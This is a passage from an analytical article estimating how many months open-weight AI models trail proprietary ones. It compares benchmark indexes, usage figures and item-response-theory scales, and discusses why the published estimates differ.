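The same split appears among OpenAI's models. Between September 4 and 16, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 27% of the OpenAI tokens on Vercel's gateway but 71% of the spending on OpenAI. Cheap models process most of the text but account for a minority of the spending, whether or not their weights are open. The 56% is therefore mainly evidence that open-weight models are cheap and good enough for a lot of work, not that they match the best proprietary models.

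OpenRouter's rankings are even more lopsided. 陈 (2026), in *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung*, an article on the Chinese state-run site China.org.cn, reports that Chinese models processed 62.22 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in one week of late September, while American models processed 14.2 trillion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first with 19.6 trillion. GLM-5.3-Flash, which scores 28 on version 5, less than half of Opus's score, came second with 16.3 trillion.

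Chinese models and open-weight models aren't the same category, and neither OpenRouter nor Vercel is a fair sample of the market. Both services attract developers who like to switch between models, while a company that has settled on Claude or GPT may buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Both services' figures also leave out use on people's own machines.

DeepSeek ranked first, but Dax Raad estimated, according to VnExpress, that a single server rack could have handled nearly all of a day's DeepSeek traffic there. Both could be right if most of that traffic came from agents rereading cached text, because the servers would then have had far less work to do than the token total suggests. At September's rate, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alone was processing about 32 million tokens a second. GLM-5.3 wrote only 1.3 tokens for every 100 it read in its index run, and at that ratio DeepSeek would have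 had to write about 400,000 new tokens a second, so trillions of tokens could still amount to a fairly small business.

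## Are open-weight models further behind in time?

Open-weight models have probably not fallen much further behind in time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best proprietary models when Moonshot released its weights in November, and most other estimates from 2026 put open-weight models three to seven months behind. This lag is the time between a proprietary model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. It depends on the subject and how it is measured, but nothing suggests that it quadrupled in October as the gap in points did.

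### Why a point isn't worth the same in every version

Claude Opus 5 scored 19 points lower on version 5 of the index than on v4.1.1, although the model had not changed. Comparing models' scores across versions therefore mixes the change in the tests with any difference between the models. Small corrections also affect scores. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, each a point higher than in October, probably because of the CritPt regrade.

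Comparing two gaps, such as the 3 points under v4.3 and the 12 under version 5, avoids that mistake but has a problem of its own. The same difference in ability can produce a small gap on one test and a large gap on another. In the simplest mathematical model of testing, the chance that an AI model solves a task depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

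A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the test's difficulty. Suppose one model has an ability of 3.0 and another 2.5, and both take an easy test and a hard one.

| Difficulty of the test | Model with ability 3.0 | Model with ability 2.5 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 92% | 3 |
| 2.7 | 57% | 45% | 12 |

The gap goes from 3 points to 12 although neither model has changed, because both are near the ceiling on the easy test.

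These numbers are only an illustration, chosen to produce the two gaps. The real scores on v4.3 weren't close to the ceiling, with Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi at 55. Scores on the previous version, v4.2, were also well below the ceiling. In September, Goodtech's *L'IA ouverte talonne les géants propriétaires* (2026) reported scores of 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 59.7 for Kimi K3.

The curve is steepest near the middle of the scale, where it rises by 25 percentage points per unit of ability. Under the formula, scores of 58% and 55% correspond to a difference in ability of 0.12, which can produce a gap of at most about 3 points on a test of any difficulty. The version 5 scores, 58 and 46, correspond to a difference of 0.48, four times as large.

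Scores on some tests can be near their maximum even when the average is not, and Kimi K3 had already reached 89% on AA-LCR. By the earlier estimates, Opus earned about 72% of the available points on the three tests that version 5 removed, and Kimi earned about 68%, a difference in ability of about 0.2. On two new tests with a combined weight of 30% and the ideal difficulty for separating the two models, the same difference would give Opus a lead of at most 1.5 index points, compared with about 1 point on the old tests. The ceiling on the old tests therefore probably explains about half a point of the 9-point widening.

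The formula assumes that every test separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, but long, strictly graded tasks separate them more sharply. For this difference to explain Opus's leads on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science, those tests would have to separate models four to five times as sharply as the old tests do. Most of the widening therefore seems to come from Kimi being weaker at the new kinds of work, and little of it from the scale itself.

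### Putting models of different dates on one scale

Artificial Analysis' Progress Index tracks the capability of models over time on "one continuous scale". The company's *AI Trends* calls it an item response theory estimate of general capability across its evaluations. Examiners use item response theory, a family of statistical methods from educational testing, to compare students who took different tests.

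The method runs a formula like the one above in reverse. It starts from a table of results with many blanks, because old models took old tests, new models took new ones, and only some took both. The models that took both link the two parts of the table. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results at once. Many versions also fit a steepness for each test.

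If models that do well on everything else score only 20% on a new test, the program rates the test as hard and leaves its estimates of their abilities roughly unchanged, whereas a weighted average like the Intelligence Index would drop. Scores from 2024 and December 2026 can therefore be plotted on the same chart on the Progress Index.

The research group Epoch AI had earlier built a similar measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method, which estimates model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single numerical scale. Epoch AI explains that the scale is linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but the units are arbitrary and only differences between models are meaningful.

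A common scale can still shift as new results come in. In October 2025, Epoch AI likened a gap of about 7 ECI points to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In the table behind its May 2026 estimate, the same two models are less than 3 points apart. The models hadn't changed, so the shift must come from new data or changes to the calculation.

Both scales also reduce a model to one number. That works well if a model that is better at one thing tends to be better at everything, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's performance is very uneven, so its place on the Progress Index depends on how many tests of each kind Artificial Analysis includes. The Progress Index also shows each model at its highest-scoring effort setting, so it doesn't adjust for Opus costing much more per task than Kimi.

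### Kimi's lag on the Progress Index

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index to measure the lag in days. For each major open-weight release, he took the day its weights became public and looked back to the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had at least the same score. He gives these results:

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
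|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro has the shortest lag of the five, although its 12-point deficit started the argument about version 5. It scored 337 on the Progress Index, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1.

By December 3, Kimi was 93 days behind, 29 more than on November 4, when its weights came out. This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, even if the proprietary labs release nothing new.

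Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, is the best American open-weight model by this measure. Its score of 323 put it 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, because Claude Fable 5 had reached that level in June. The best available open-weight model is therefore about six months behind the frontier for a company that can't or won't use Chinese models, and about three months behind for one that can.

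A small change in score can change the lag a lot, because proprietary progress comes in jumps. If Kimi had scored 323 instead of 337, a drop of 4%, its match would have been Fable 5, and it would have been 148 days behind on November 4 instead of 64.

Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They also calculate that if Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before the company released Fable 5. If Anthropic already had a model as good as Fable 5 in February, Ergo was 289 days behind that model on December 1.

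But Amazon and Moonshot also had their models before the public did. A fair comparison of the labs' abilities would use the date each model finished training, which labs rarely publish. For someone choosing a model, the public release dates are more relevant.

The lag also doesn't show how long the next catch-up will take. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Progress Index with 368, and no open-weight model has reached that level. Kimi took 64 days to match Fable 5.1, but the lag for Fable 5.2 can't be measured until an open-weight model matches it.

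### Did the new tests change the lag?

The Intelligence Index's own scores allow a rough check. When Artificial Analysis launched v4.3 in September, no proprietary model scored above 53. Kimi scored 55 on October 23, therefore less than seven weeks after the first proprietary model reached that score.

Kimi scored 46 on version 5. Fable 5.1 was among the ten highest-scoring models when version 5 launched, so it probably scored at least 46 too. In that case, Kimi was at least 52 days behind when it launched. If Fable 5 had also reached 46, the lag would be 136 days, but Fable 5 is below Kimi on the Progress Index.

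So the new tests may have lengthened the lag by only one to a few weeks, even though the gap in points quadrupled. This is possible because proprietary models have improved very quickly on the new tests. Claude Opus 5, released in July, scores 44 on version 5, and Opus 5.5 had reached 58 by October. At that rate, Anthropic's Opus models gain twelve points in less than three months.

The gap in points can also grow while the lag in time stays the same. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's scale, about 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind both before and after that release, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score in November 2025.

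### Estimates of about four months

Before version 5 came out, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), since January 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated a lag of three months, or about 7 points. The difference of one month and about one point is too small to establish that the lag is growing.

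The scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6 a range from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 had passed the bottom of that range more than eight months before K2.6 came out, and no model in Epoch's table had reached the top by then. Taken literally, the range allows a lag of anything from zero to eight months. The real uncertainty is smaller, because the models' scores depend on many of the same tests and would tend to rise or fall together, but a precise lag for a single model is still somewhat unreliable.

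Epoch compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Converting the points into time at OpenAI's pace would therefore give about twice Epoch's four months. Points and months don't convert neatly because the point gap is the distance to today's leader, while the lag is measured back to the first model that was as good as today's best open-weight one.

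Mozilla reached a similar figure from a different kind of evidence. The nonprofit METR tests AI models on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. The length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag is

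log₂(1.74) × 5.5 months = 0.8 × 5.5 months = 4.4 months

Mozilla calls this a simplified reproduction of METR's method. It also found a doubling time of 3.9 months for open models, shorter than for proprietary ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

A forecast from June is a good reason not to rely on extrapolating the lag. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Jamie Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and drew a line through it. The line reached zero around December 3, 2026, though Dborin didn't take his title very seriously. On December 3, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

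Dborin repeated the calculation for 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, but the lag on most of the other measures grew moderately. The apparent convergence on the main index therefore came largely from coding.

Four of the 18 measures are composites, including the Intelligence Index itself and the coding index, so some tests count more than once. Some of the others, such as MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, are old tests on which the best models score close together, so a tiny difference in score can shift the measured lag by months. The average is still better evidence than the single trend line, because a surge in one subject affects it less.

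Another calculation from the same month shows how much the lag can vary on a single index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) applied v4.1 of the Intelligence Index to models of all dates, which avoids mixing versions. He counted only the 23 models, out of 324, that had beaten every earlier open-weight model. The lag ranged from 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model that June.

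Using one version of the index for every date makes the early part of yaroslavvb's chart less reliable than the recent part. The tests in v4.1 were so hard for models from 2023 that they all scored near the floor, where their order was partly noise. He left out a small model, Solar Mini, because v4.1 ranked it above models that were clearly stronger at the time.

Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests should span the whole history, because every benchmark belongs to a particular period. They therefore divided the history into eras and tested each era's models separately. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, an open-weight model took 8.5 months to match the first closed one. In the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

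They conclude that the catch-up time has halved with each era. But three eras are very few for a trend, and their measure is the time taken to match the first model of each era. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Open-weight labs could match the first model of each era faster and still stay equally far behind the current leader.

### Longer lags in particular subjects

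Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that they trail by six to seven months on a version of the ECI limited to cyber skills, with GLM-5.3 the best of them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, so the current figure could be different.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a slightly shorter lag in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI runs its own evaluations, so this is independent evidence that open-weight models had been catching up before the autumn. Its estimate overlaps with Epoch's, so Epoch's higher figure doesn't show that the lag has grown since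 July.

The lag is similar on a very different task. In September, Epoch tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photos and found open-weight models about seven months behind. The best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. When scores rise that fast, a seven-month lag can mean a very large difference in what the models can do.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, estimates that open-weight models are 8 to 12 months behind proprietary ones in coding. Dborin found a gap of only one or two months on the coding index. Both could be right if open-weight models do better on coding tests than in everyday programming.

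Cloutier and colleagues' experience is consistent with this. They prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own set of tests, which covers software engineering and other work by AI agents. They attribute this partly to the products Anthropic has built around its models, such as Claude Code, and largely to the limits of benchmarks. If the main reason is that labs train toward public tests, a lag measured on those tests will usually be shorter than the real one.

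### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it measures | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index, when its weights came out | November 2026 | 2.1 |
| Raschka | The same model a month later | December 2026 | 3.1 |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on v4.1 of the Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Average on the ECI since January | May 2026 | 4 |
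| Mozilla | Length of tasks in METR's data | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Dborin | Average of 18 measures | June 2026 | Just under 5 |
| Cloutier and colleagues | Time to pass Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Ethan Mollick | Coding | | 8 to 12 |

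Much of the spread in the estimates comes from which subject they measure. The general measures mostly fall between two and five months, and the estimates for particular subjects are mostly longer. This may be partly because people single out subjects where they suspect a problem. A general measure also lets a model make up for a weakness in one subject with a strength in another, as Kimi does with its terminal skills.

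The choice of dates matters nearly as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score stayed the same, but the model was 52 days behind on the day Moonshot announced it, 64 days behind when people could download it and 93 days behind on December 3. The announcement date is best for judging how close Moonshot is to Anthropic, and the download date is best for judging what an independent user could run.

The average lag over time also tends to be longer than the lag on the day of a good release. Between November 4 and December 3, Kimi's lag averaged about 78 days, two weeks more than on the first day. Months without a strong open-weight release raise the average further, so Raschka's 64 days and Epoch's four months could both be accurate even if the two scales agreed perfectly.

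Someone who uses a single open-weight model for everything will be further behind on some tasks than Dborin's average across tests suggests. Dborin compares the best open-weight model on each test with the best closed one, and these can be different models from test to test. On version 5, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the best open-weight model on FrontierCode and Kimi is the best on Terminal-Bench 4.0. A customer could get close to the combined performance of the best open-weight models only by switching between them for different tasks.

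Almost all of these estimates come from before version 5, and Raschka's is the only one in the table that includes Kimi K3.1 Pro. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarizes a talk in which Artificial Analysis' George Cameron said the lag had been roughly three to nine months since mid-2023. Kimi's lag of 64 days at release is below that range and Ergo's 175 days is well inside it, so the autumn's releases don't show open-weight models falling further behind in time.
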